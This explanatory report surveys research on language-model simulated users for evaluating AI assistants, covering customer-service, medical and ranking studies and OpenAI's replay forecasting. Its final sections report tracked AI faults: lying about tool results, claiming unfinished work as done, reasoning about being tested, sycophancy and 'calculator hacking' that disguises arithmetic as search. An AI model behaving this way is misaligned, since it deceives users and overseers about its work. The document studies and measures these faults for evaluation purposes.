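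The researchers then trained a model, UserLM, on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would end the conversation. The larger version, UserLM-8B, avoided answering its own question 94% of the time and kept to its original request 95% of the time.

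They also trained the same model from two starting points, one before assistant training and one after it. They then compared the two versions' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. On users' messages from a separate collection, the version that started after assistant training had a perplexity of 27.25, while the other had one no higher than 14.92. Both learned from the same conversations, so this is good evidence that assistant training makes it harder for a model to learn how users write.

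That explanation does not account for UserLM-8B's result in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per turn, while people used 2.6. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, with a score of 80.0 against 72.4. The other three specialised models had overall scores between 46.9 and 67.2.

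The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions, not to realistic behaviour. Their explanation is plausible because a τ-bench customer must track names, reservation codes and conditions, while UserLM learned to work from a brief summary. UserLM-8B is also a small model, so its poor result does not rule out assistant training as a cause of GPT-4o's cooperativeness. The result does show that a convincing simulated customer also needs to follow detailed instructions, which assistants are good at.

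The effect of UserLM on test scores is just as hard to interpret. Naous and colleagues simulated conversations about 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. But in 43.8% of conversations, UserLM-8B added demands that were not in the original task, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, and this could explain some of the lower score. No people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users.

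Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about which simulator sounds more human. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average of 80 out of 100 for seeming human, compared with 3 for GPT-4o and 90 for real users. But in *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a language model rated the authenticity of UserLM's messages at about 50 and GPT-4o's at about 90. The rating model had no access to what the real user had written, and it may have given higher scores to fluent messages like those assistants write.

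Training on suitable conversations can make even an assistant model less patient. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google collection of more than 4,000 conversations between paid participants and an assistant for choosing clothes. Some participants spoke to a useful assistant and others to one that Google had made confusing and unhelpful, but they did not know which they had. The researchers then compared three simulated users based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only instructions, the second also received examples of similar human conversations, and the third was trained further on the participants' conversations.

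The version given only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, even when their examples or training data came only from conversations with the good assistant. The trained version started from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already had assistant training, so such training does not permanently prevent a model from acting like an annoyed customer. A classifier still identified nearly all the simulated conversations, partly by their perfect grammar and predictable turns.

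### Telling a model to act more like a person

Changing the simulator's instructions would be much cheaper than collecting thousands of conversations. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 25 airline tasks and 25 shop tasks. In a persona prompt, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask clarifying questions, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

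| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| USI | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human figures, but doubt moved past them, and the model expressed emotion less often despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, mostly because the score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and the calibration error grew.

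The fall in the score for emotion from 100 to 70 may depend on about two messages. If the 50 conversations averaged eight user turns each, 1.3% of turns would be about five messages and 0.7% about three. The experiment shows that improving some habits can worsen others, but it is too small to show that better instructions can't work.

Descriptions of mood can also make a simulated customer less realistic. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, found that the instruction to be "extremely distraught" made Llama 3 70B write stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. They call this exaggeration Directive Amplification. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's original instructions, and 514 when the researchers removed the descriptions of behaviour but kept the facts of the task.

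Scores are hard to compare when different models play the customer, because the same script can produce a mildly annoyed person or a theatrical one. Removing the descriptions raised the agent's average success rate on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. A separate study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues), found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user.

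### Copying the habits of real users

Zhu and colleagues wanted to base simulated users on the habits of real people rather than on invented personalities. They selected English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o and had GPT-4o write a profile of each user. Each of the 7,275 profiles contains up to 15 instructions, usually with examples from the user's own messages. One profile tells the simulator to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation and quotes the user writing "hmm i think the older people". The examples are meant to show how strong a habit should be, so that the simulator doesn't exaggerate it.

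The researchers tested the profiles by having GPT-4o recreate 600 real conversations, both with the profiles and without them. They first removed any examples taken from the conversation being recreated, so the simulator could not copy its wording. A separate copy of GPT-4o then compared each simulated user with the original on five characteristics. It judged them to match 24.2% of the time without profiles and 45.3% with them.

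One characteristic, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time in both conditions, which raised both averages. On the other four, which cover personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing, the profiles raised the average from about 7% to 33%, but most comparisons still failed. Writing style was the hardest to reproduce, matching 26.2% of the time, because GPT-4o struggled to write messy text even when told to. Two conversations by the same person wouldn't always match either, and without knowing how often they do, it's hard to judge how close 33% is to the best possible result.

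The researchers then used randomly chosen profiles in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six models as simulated users. Giving the simulated users a profile in addition to the task reduced the agent's average success rate from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on shop tasks.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With gpt-oss-20b playing the customer, the agent's success rate rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to gpt-oss-20b ignoring the instructions that contained the profiles, in which case the customers' habits can't have caused it. Chance also had a large effect. With GPT-4o playing the customer and no profile, two runs of the same 50 airline tasks gave success rates of 42% and 50%.

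Some of the agent's failures with simulated customers seem realistic. One customer who wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" wanted compensation, but the agent cancelled the booking. Other failures happen because the simulator abandons its task. In one case, the simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but its profile made it so agreeable that it accepted a cancellation the first time. The agent failed the test, but a real customer with that goal might have refused. A lower success rate therefore isn't enough to show that a simulator has become more realistic.

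The profiles also come from a particular group of people. Among WildChat users whose age the researchers could find or estimate, 72% were under 35. WildChat users were talking to a general chatbot, often for entertainment or technical questions, and may write differently when an airline has lost their booking. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) points out that RealUserSim can draw only on users in its source collection, and proposes a model that generates new profiles from learned patterns. This could add variety, but the shop would still need conversations from its own kind of customer to check whether the mix was right.

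### Difficult customers and undetected faults

Some researchers make simulated users difficult on purpose. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), the simulated users ask for unavailable services, go off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages. They still provide everything the agent needs to finish the task, which avoids one of the problems with RealUserSim's profiles. On τ-bench, agents performed much worse with these users.

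How well more recent agents perform also depends on what the customer says. *XYEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 90% of τ²-bench's airline tasks with the usual simulated users but 52% when the simulated users made misleading suggestions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 86% and 64%. These are stress tests, since ordinary customers are sometimes mistaken but not in every conversation.

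Simulated users can also be too capable or too easily satisfied. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions in which people asked agents to build things such as websites and games. One real user complained that a program's display was "just like not updating". One simulator, playing the same user, identified the faulty function and supplied code to fix another problem. Across all sessions, that simulator included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

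Another simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, and another offered only prompts for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A test that relied on its feedback would not have detected the main difference between the agents.

MIMESIS-9B, a model trained specifically to act as a user, scored 51 out of 100 in this comparison, the lowest of the six. Its low score is consistent with UserLM's poor result on τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 5 with a detailed profile of each user scored highest, at 70, but it received more information than MIMESIS-9B and could also inspect the agent's files. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed both the scoring method and the winning simulator.

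The same study tested whether existing measures could detect bad simulators. The researchers introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them. This may be partly because the index was designed for customer-service chats. But it also compares averages across many conversations, so it can miss a simulated user that matches people's average message length and politeness but approves a website that doesn't work.

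## Whether results with simulated users predict results with people

A simulated user can be useful without resembling a person, as long as tests with it give the same results as tests with people. Close resemblance doesn't guarantee this. A program that copied customers' spelling and bad temper perfectly but always supplied the order number could still make a shop's AI assistant look too good. The book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the ability to predict performance with real users the ultimate measure of a simulator's success.

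Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator used to train an agent should behave as much like people as possible, whereas one used to evaluate an agent should predict how well the agent will do with people. In their experiment, the simulator that behaved more like people was sometimes worse at predicting the agent's performance with them.

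A simulator might predict which agent will do better with people, how often each will succeed, or why each will fail. In an example from Bernard and Balog, two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator estimates the rates at 5% and 80%, and another at 15% and 25%. Both rank the agents correctly, but a developer who relied on the 80% figure would release an agent that fails with four in five real users. To fix the agents, a developer also needs to know whether they fail for the same reasons with simulated users as with people, which can't be determined from these success rates.

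The case for testing on simulated users rests on four assumptions:

- Simulated users behave enough like people for the system to meet the same difficulties with both.
- Any error that remains is about the same for every system tested.
- Another reasonable simulator would give about the same result.
- The results are as accurate for one group of users as for another.

A shop that is only choosing between two versions of its assistant can tolerate an error that affects both equally. If version A is truly 3 points better, version B scores higher in simulation only when the error raises B's score relative to A's by more than 3 points.

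### Patients who leave out symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the same medical scenarios on models alone, on simulated patients and on people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing symptoms that "you" have at home. The task was to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind that choice. Four other doctors drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

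The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK through Prolific and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. For comparison, they gave the scenarios directly to the three models. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient, consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
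|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right level of care about as often as people using their own methods, mostly search engines and trusted health websites, but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The models did worse with people partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their score when given the whole scenario. Participants also had trouble interpreting the advice. The models suggested an average of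 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Simulated patients reproduced some of this loss. Replacing the direct test with a simulated conversation removed more than half of the gap between the models' score and people's for naming conditions, but none of the gap for the level of care.

The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that people's scores rose by 10 points for every 10-point rise in simulated patients' scores. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so a scenario that simulated patients handled well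 was no more likely to go well with people. Ten scenarios give only a rough estimate, but even the least certain slope for naming conditions had an uncertainty range of −0.52 to 0.50, which excludes 1.

One reason is that the simulated patients varied little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. People given the same scenario noticed different symptoms, asked different questions and reached different conclusions.

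The participants were not ill, so the study doesn't show how well real patients would do. Someone with a severe headache may describe it better than someone who has read about one, or may be too frightened to describe it clearly. The simulated patients also had only short instructions to use lay language and not to invent symptoms.

The models are also old. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and a current model might ask better questions and draw out the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help people more or only widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what its users learn from it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5 did best. But the study included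 no lay users, so it doesn't show whether patients now benefit more from talking to a model.

### Calibration error on 18 shopping tasks

An average success rate can be nearly right even when the simulation is wrong about most tasks. Seshadri and colleagues measured this on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran the benchmark's 115 shop tasks five times each, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of them.

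To compare the results, the researchers calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which the User-Sim Index also includes:

ECE = Σ w × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

The sum is over the levels of difficulty, and w is the share of people's attempts at each level. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its assistant completes 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones with simulated customers, and 60% and 30% with people. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 percentage points. The average success rates, 50% and 45%, differ by only 5 points because the simulation's overestimate on easy tasks partly cancels its underestimate on hard ones.

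The American participants' results were very similar to this example. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with them and 50% with simulated customers, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks that had succeeded three times in five.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The group of "hardest" tasks is therefore likely to include some that failed every run by chance, and these would succeed more often in another five runs with the same simulated customer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

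The size of the effect depends on the tasks' true success rates, which five runs can't establish. If all rates between 0% and 100% were equally common, tasks that succeeded k times in five would have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7. That average is 14.3% for tasks that always failed, which would account for nearly half of the 30.8 points. It is 57.1% for tasks that succeeded three times, which would account for only 3 of the 21 points between 60% and 39.0%. Regression to the mean therefore explains little of people's lower success on these moderately difficult tasks, although there were only three of them and chance may have made the gap look larger.

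On the same assumption, the sorting alone would have given even a perfect simulator a calibration error of at least 8.6 points on average. The figure would be lower if most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Either way, 15.1 points overstates how badly the simulated customers predicted people's results. Rerunning the simulation on the 18 chosen tasks and comparing people's results with only the new runs would remove this distortion.

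Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks after instructing the simulated customer to use fewer polite expressions. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they took as a sign that the levels depend on how the simulated customer behaves. But if the tasks' true success rates were evenly spread, about 11 would have moved by chance alone.

### Other simulators and other customers

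Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 shop tasks with four models playing the customer, three times each. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched the simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 while changing the agent could record a 9-point improvement even if the agent was no better. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

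Comparing agents with the same simulator avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show which success rate is closest to the truth. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different simulator would change the ranking of agents, because it included only one agent.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants from the other countries were aged 18 to 34.

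| | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulation's average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The sorting of tasks can't explain that difference, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

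The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Dialect may not explain all of it, since the groups also differed in race and perhaps in ways the researchers didn't measure. Among the younger participants, differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

A shop could try to fix the problem by giving its simulated customers more varied identities. Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o play customers with names typical of India, Kenya or Nigeria who lived in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks again each time. Even so, the experiment gives a shop no reason to assume that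 a simulated customer with a Kenyan name will predict how Kenyan customers fare.

### Getting the ranking right

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from comparisons of several systems. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models without knowing which was which, then rank them. Two models had extra training on people's preferences, and one of these was also adapted to each participant. A third received a description of the participant in its instructions, and the fourth was an ordinary model. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, playing each participant from a profile of their background, values and wishes for how AI should behave.

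The simulated participants, taken together, ranked all four models in the same order as people did, and a random ranking would match by chance one time in 24. The models' strengths estimated from the simulated participants had a correlation of 0.98 with those estimated from the human rankings, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four models.

The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. Its favourite was the same as the matching person's in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. When Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the scores that person had given the models, the favourites agreed 68.8% of the time. A method that is barely better than chance for each person can still get the overall order right if its mistakes don't favour any one model, because such mistakes cancel out over hundreds of rankings.

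When GPT-4o ranked the conversations, it chose the first one it read as the best in 44.9% of cases and the last one in 7.2%. People showed only a slight preference for the last one. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order each time, so this bias affected all four models equally. A fixed order would have given the first model a large advantage.

The simulation may also have got the order right partly because people and simulated participants both preferred longer answers, to about the same degree. In the conversations with people, the two specially trained models wrote first replies averaging 355 characters, the ordinary model 306 and the model with the participant's description 262. Ranking the models by length alone would have nearly reproduced people's order. The simulation might do less well if the competing models wrote answers of similar length.

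### Profiles taken from real conversations

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether detailed profiles make simulated users better at predicting people's ratings. They paid 107 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. Some workers chose a mathematics problem and asked for tutoring, while others chose a document to write, such as an email or a story. Afterwards, the workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

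GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. The basic simulator received the task and some background, and reasoned about the conversation before writing each message. The profile-based simulators also received details such as how often a user asked for clarification, how thoroughly they answered questions or what tone they wanted in a document. For each activity, the researchers divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by either problem difficulty or document type. They compared the order of the groups' ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

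The best profiles raised this correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as one with a person, so a developer could test dozens of versions of an assistant with simulated users and save the paid participants for the few most promising.

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation whose rating they were trying to predict. If a profile describes a frustrated user who keeps asking for explanations, the user may have behaved that way partly because the assistant was bad. A developer testing a new assistant would have profiles only from conversations with older assistants.

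Results for the nine assistants as a whole were less consistent. For tutoring, the rank correlation was 0.97 with the basic simulator and 0.88 with the profile that had worked best across the 27 groups. For documents, it was 0.22 with the basic simulator and 0.37 with the best profile. However, people gave seven of the nine assistants average document ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so people's ranking of those seven may have been largely chance. The ordinary correlation, which accounts for how far apart the ratings are, was still 0.93 with the best profile, because the simulation also gave low ratings to the assistants that people clearly disliked.

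A developer can therefore use a simulator like this to detect when one assistant is much worse than another, but it may not distinguish between two good ones. Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, including GPT-5, and 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for conversations about documents. No people rated the newer assistants in the study, so it doesn't show whether the simulators ranked them correctly.

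The experiment also shows that simulated users can write more like people without predicting results with people any better. Their messages were most like people's when they had both a profile and a limit on message length. But adding the limit to the full profile reduced the correlation for documents from 0.70 to 0.64.

### A customer who changes with the assistant

A fair comparison of two assistants requires the same kinds of customers for both. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that giving two simulated customers identical instructions doesn't guarantee this. They call the problem user drift.

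In one example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other more generally. The instructions don't specify how fit the man is, so the model has to fill that in as it writes. To keep the conversation coherent, it may answer the technical coach as a serious athlete and the general coach as someone who rarely exercises. If the simulated man then prefers the general coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have turned him into someone easier to please.

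A real person's fitness doesn't depend on which coach he happens to meet. In a trial with people, random assignment gives both coaches a similar mix of athletes and inactive people, apart from chance. With simulated users, the mix can depend on the coach. Let q be the share of each type of user in the conversations with a version of an assistant, and s that version's success rate with the type. The simulated difference between versions A and B is then:

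Σ q_A s_A − Σ q_B s_B = Σ q_A (s_A − s_B) + Σ (q_A − q_B) s_B

The first sum on the right is the difference between the versions with the same mix of users. The second is the effect of user drift. Suppose both versions of the shop's assistant solve 90% of problems for confident customers and 70% for hesitant ones. Version A uses technical language, and 70% of its simulated customers are confident. Version B uses plainer language, and only 40% are. Version A scores 84% and version B 78% although they are equally good, because the second sum accounts for the whole 6-point difference.

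Drift is a change during the conversation in traits that a simulated customer would have had before it began, such as age, knowledge or political views. If the customer becomes angry because an assistant gives three wrong answers, that isn't drift. The assistant caused the anger, so the test should include it.

Lin and colleagues checked whether two agents had in effect talked to different populations of simulated users. After each simulated user had talked to one of the agents, they asked it about traits that the conversation couldn't have changed, such as race, citizenship and political party. If the answers differed between the two agents by more than chance would explain, the populations were in effect different. Epidemiologists call such a measure a negative control outcome, because the treatment shouldn't affect it.

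In one experiment, 100 simulated users, whose instructions gave only their age and sex, asked an agent to recommend a book or film. The agent praised a particular title in half of the conversations and criticized it in the other half. Most of the language models simulating the users gave noticeably different answers about the users' backgrounds in the two conditions, though the size of the difference varied widely. For films, it was very small with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two models that the researchers expected to be worst at inferring unstated details. More capable models may therefore be more prone to this drift, because they are better at inferring what sort of person would have the conversation.

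Stating more of the user's traits in advance leaves the model less to fill in. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users for further details, added some of the answers to the simulated users' instructions and reran the experiment. This often reduced drift in the recommendation tests, particularly when the details were relevant to the choice of book or film, but it made little difference with GPT-OSS-20B. In a similar experiment with opinion surveys, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first increased drift for some models.

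DoorDash's simulated shoppers have the same order history in every run, so it can't change from one agent to another. Their patience or knowledge of food still could if the instructions don't specify them.

We don't know how often drift reverses a ranking. The experiments had no human participants, so they can't show how far the simulated results were from results with people. The two agents also gave opposite opinions of the same title, whereas two versions of a shop's assistant may differ only in how they ask for an order number. Drift would probably be smaller between such similar versions, but the true difference between them might be small too.

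### Finding the right faults

Even if simulated users give the right success rate, conversations with them may fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who read only the simulated failures might work on the agent's mistakes and miss the need to help customers who are unclear or forget part of their request.

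Role-play may exaggerate the share of failures caused by human users. A participant who overlooks a line of the instructions might not ask for the right keyboard, whereas a real customer knows which keyboard she wants. But real customers also misunderstand questions and leave things out, and a good assistant should be able to recover from these mistakes.

Some faults appear only when people describe the same problem in different ways. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Simulated patients who all describe the headache in much the same way would be less likely to reveal this inconsistency.

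Simulated users also leave out some subjects altogether. When Kirk and colleagues left the choice of topic open, only people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK or events after GPT-4o's training ended. GPT-4o, playing the same people, often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. A test with these simulated users would have missed any fault in the models' answers about recent news, however many conversations the researchers ran.

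Other faults develop over several turns. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In conversations with people, a 1-point rise in the user's score was followed by a rise of about 0.15 points in the model's next reply, so the user and the model encouraged each other's sycophancy. With simulated users, the same rise was followed by a fall of about 0.08 points. The models were more sycophantic on average with simulated users, so a developer might still have noticed the problem from a simple count of sycophantic replies. But a test of whether sycophancy builds up during a long conversation could have given opposite results with simulated users and with people.

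## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

A developer that has kept a log of an earlier assistant's conversations can replay them and have the new model write the next reply, instead of inventing test users. In June 2026, OpenAI published a detailed test of its version of this method, called deployment simulation. When the frequency of a fault changed by a large amount, replay usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. But across all the faults that OpenAI tracked, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

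### From a log to a forecast

Suppose the shop has run one assistant for a year and wants to replace the language model behind it. In one logged conversation, a customer asks about her parcel, the old assistant asks for the order number, and she types, "48213, and I want my money back". The shop keeps everything up to and including that message (the conversation prefix) and removes the rest. The new model then writes its own answer, which the customer never sees and which doesn't trigger a refund.

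Williams and colleagues turn such replies into a forecast in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations, and keep everything that came before each one.
2. Give each prefix to the new model, in a setting as close as possible to the live product, and record one reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
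4. Write a grader for every fault on the list, freeze its instructions, and count the replies it labels faulty. Their share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The graders have to stay the same because a shop that changed its definition of a rude reply between the last two steps would be comparing two different things. The first step samples messages rather than people, so the forecasts are rates per turn and don't show what share of people will encounter a fault.

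A forecast made this way is reliable only if future users send much the same messages as past ones, one reply is enough to reveal a fault, the test setting works like the live product, and the graders are accurate.

### Four releases and 20 faults

Williams and colleagues studied 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine included inventing the results of a tool, claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, and reasoning that it was being tested. GPT-5 graded every reply.

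The researchers made forecasts for three of the releases, each from conversations with the previous model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. The first was to use OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. The second was to assume that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

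For disallowed content, replay was much better than difficult prompts at predicting the direction of large changes.

| Change in the real rate | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the difficult prompts' six errors in the first row concern extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts always predicted no change. Excluding extremism, replay's lead is only 9 correct predictions out of 10 to 7 out of 10. Extremism was also so rare before GPT-5.4, at about two cases per 100,000 turns or fewer, that a few replies could determine whether the forecast was for an increase or a decrease. Still, replay could detect a change in extremist content, which is impossible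 with a test that every model passes.

Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. Replay predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

For small changes, both methods performed close to chance. This may not matter much, since a developer can more easily tolerate a fault that becomes 10% more common than one that becomes three times as common. But nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

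### Forecasting how often a fault will occur

Across the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a fault's real rate was 10 per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Those figures are less impressive when compared with the results of reusing the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5-fold. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that distinguishes common faults from rare ones will get a high correlation.

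Replay is more useful than the old rates only when it correctly predicts a change. The table shows six of the 20 faults, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
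| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. But it wrongly predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, when in fact that rate rose.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a penalty that was larger the lower the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. Replay scored better than GPT-5.2's rates for 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so the data don't support the claim that replay forecasts GPT-5.4's faults better than GPT-5.2's rates do.

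Three faults largely decided that result, because the score gives more weight to common faults and large errors. Excluding fabricated facts and calculator hacking, replay would have done better on average. Excluding lying about tools as well would have made the two methods almost equal.

Replay did better than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern is built into the comparison, because the old rate is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold for the first group, and it is hard to improve on when a rate has barely changed.

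Replay also forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did for six of nine faults, but the difficult prompts were a fairly weak baseline because the researchers converted scores into rates using a line fitted, for each fault, to results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed all the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

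### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The old model's replies didn't contain it, so a developer could not have found it by reading the old log alone. Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on replayed conversations and it found the fault, which suggests they could have caught it before the release.

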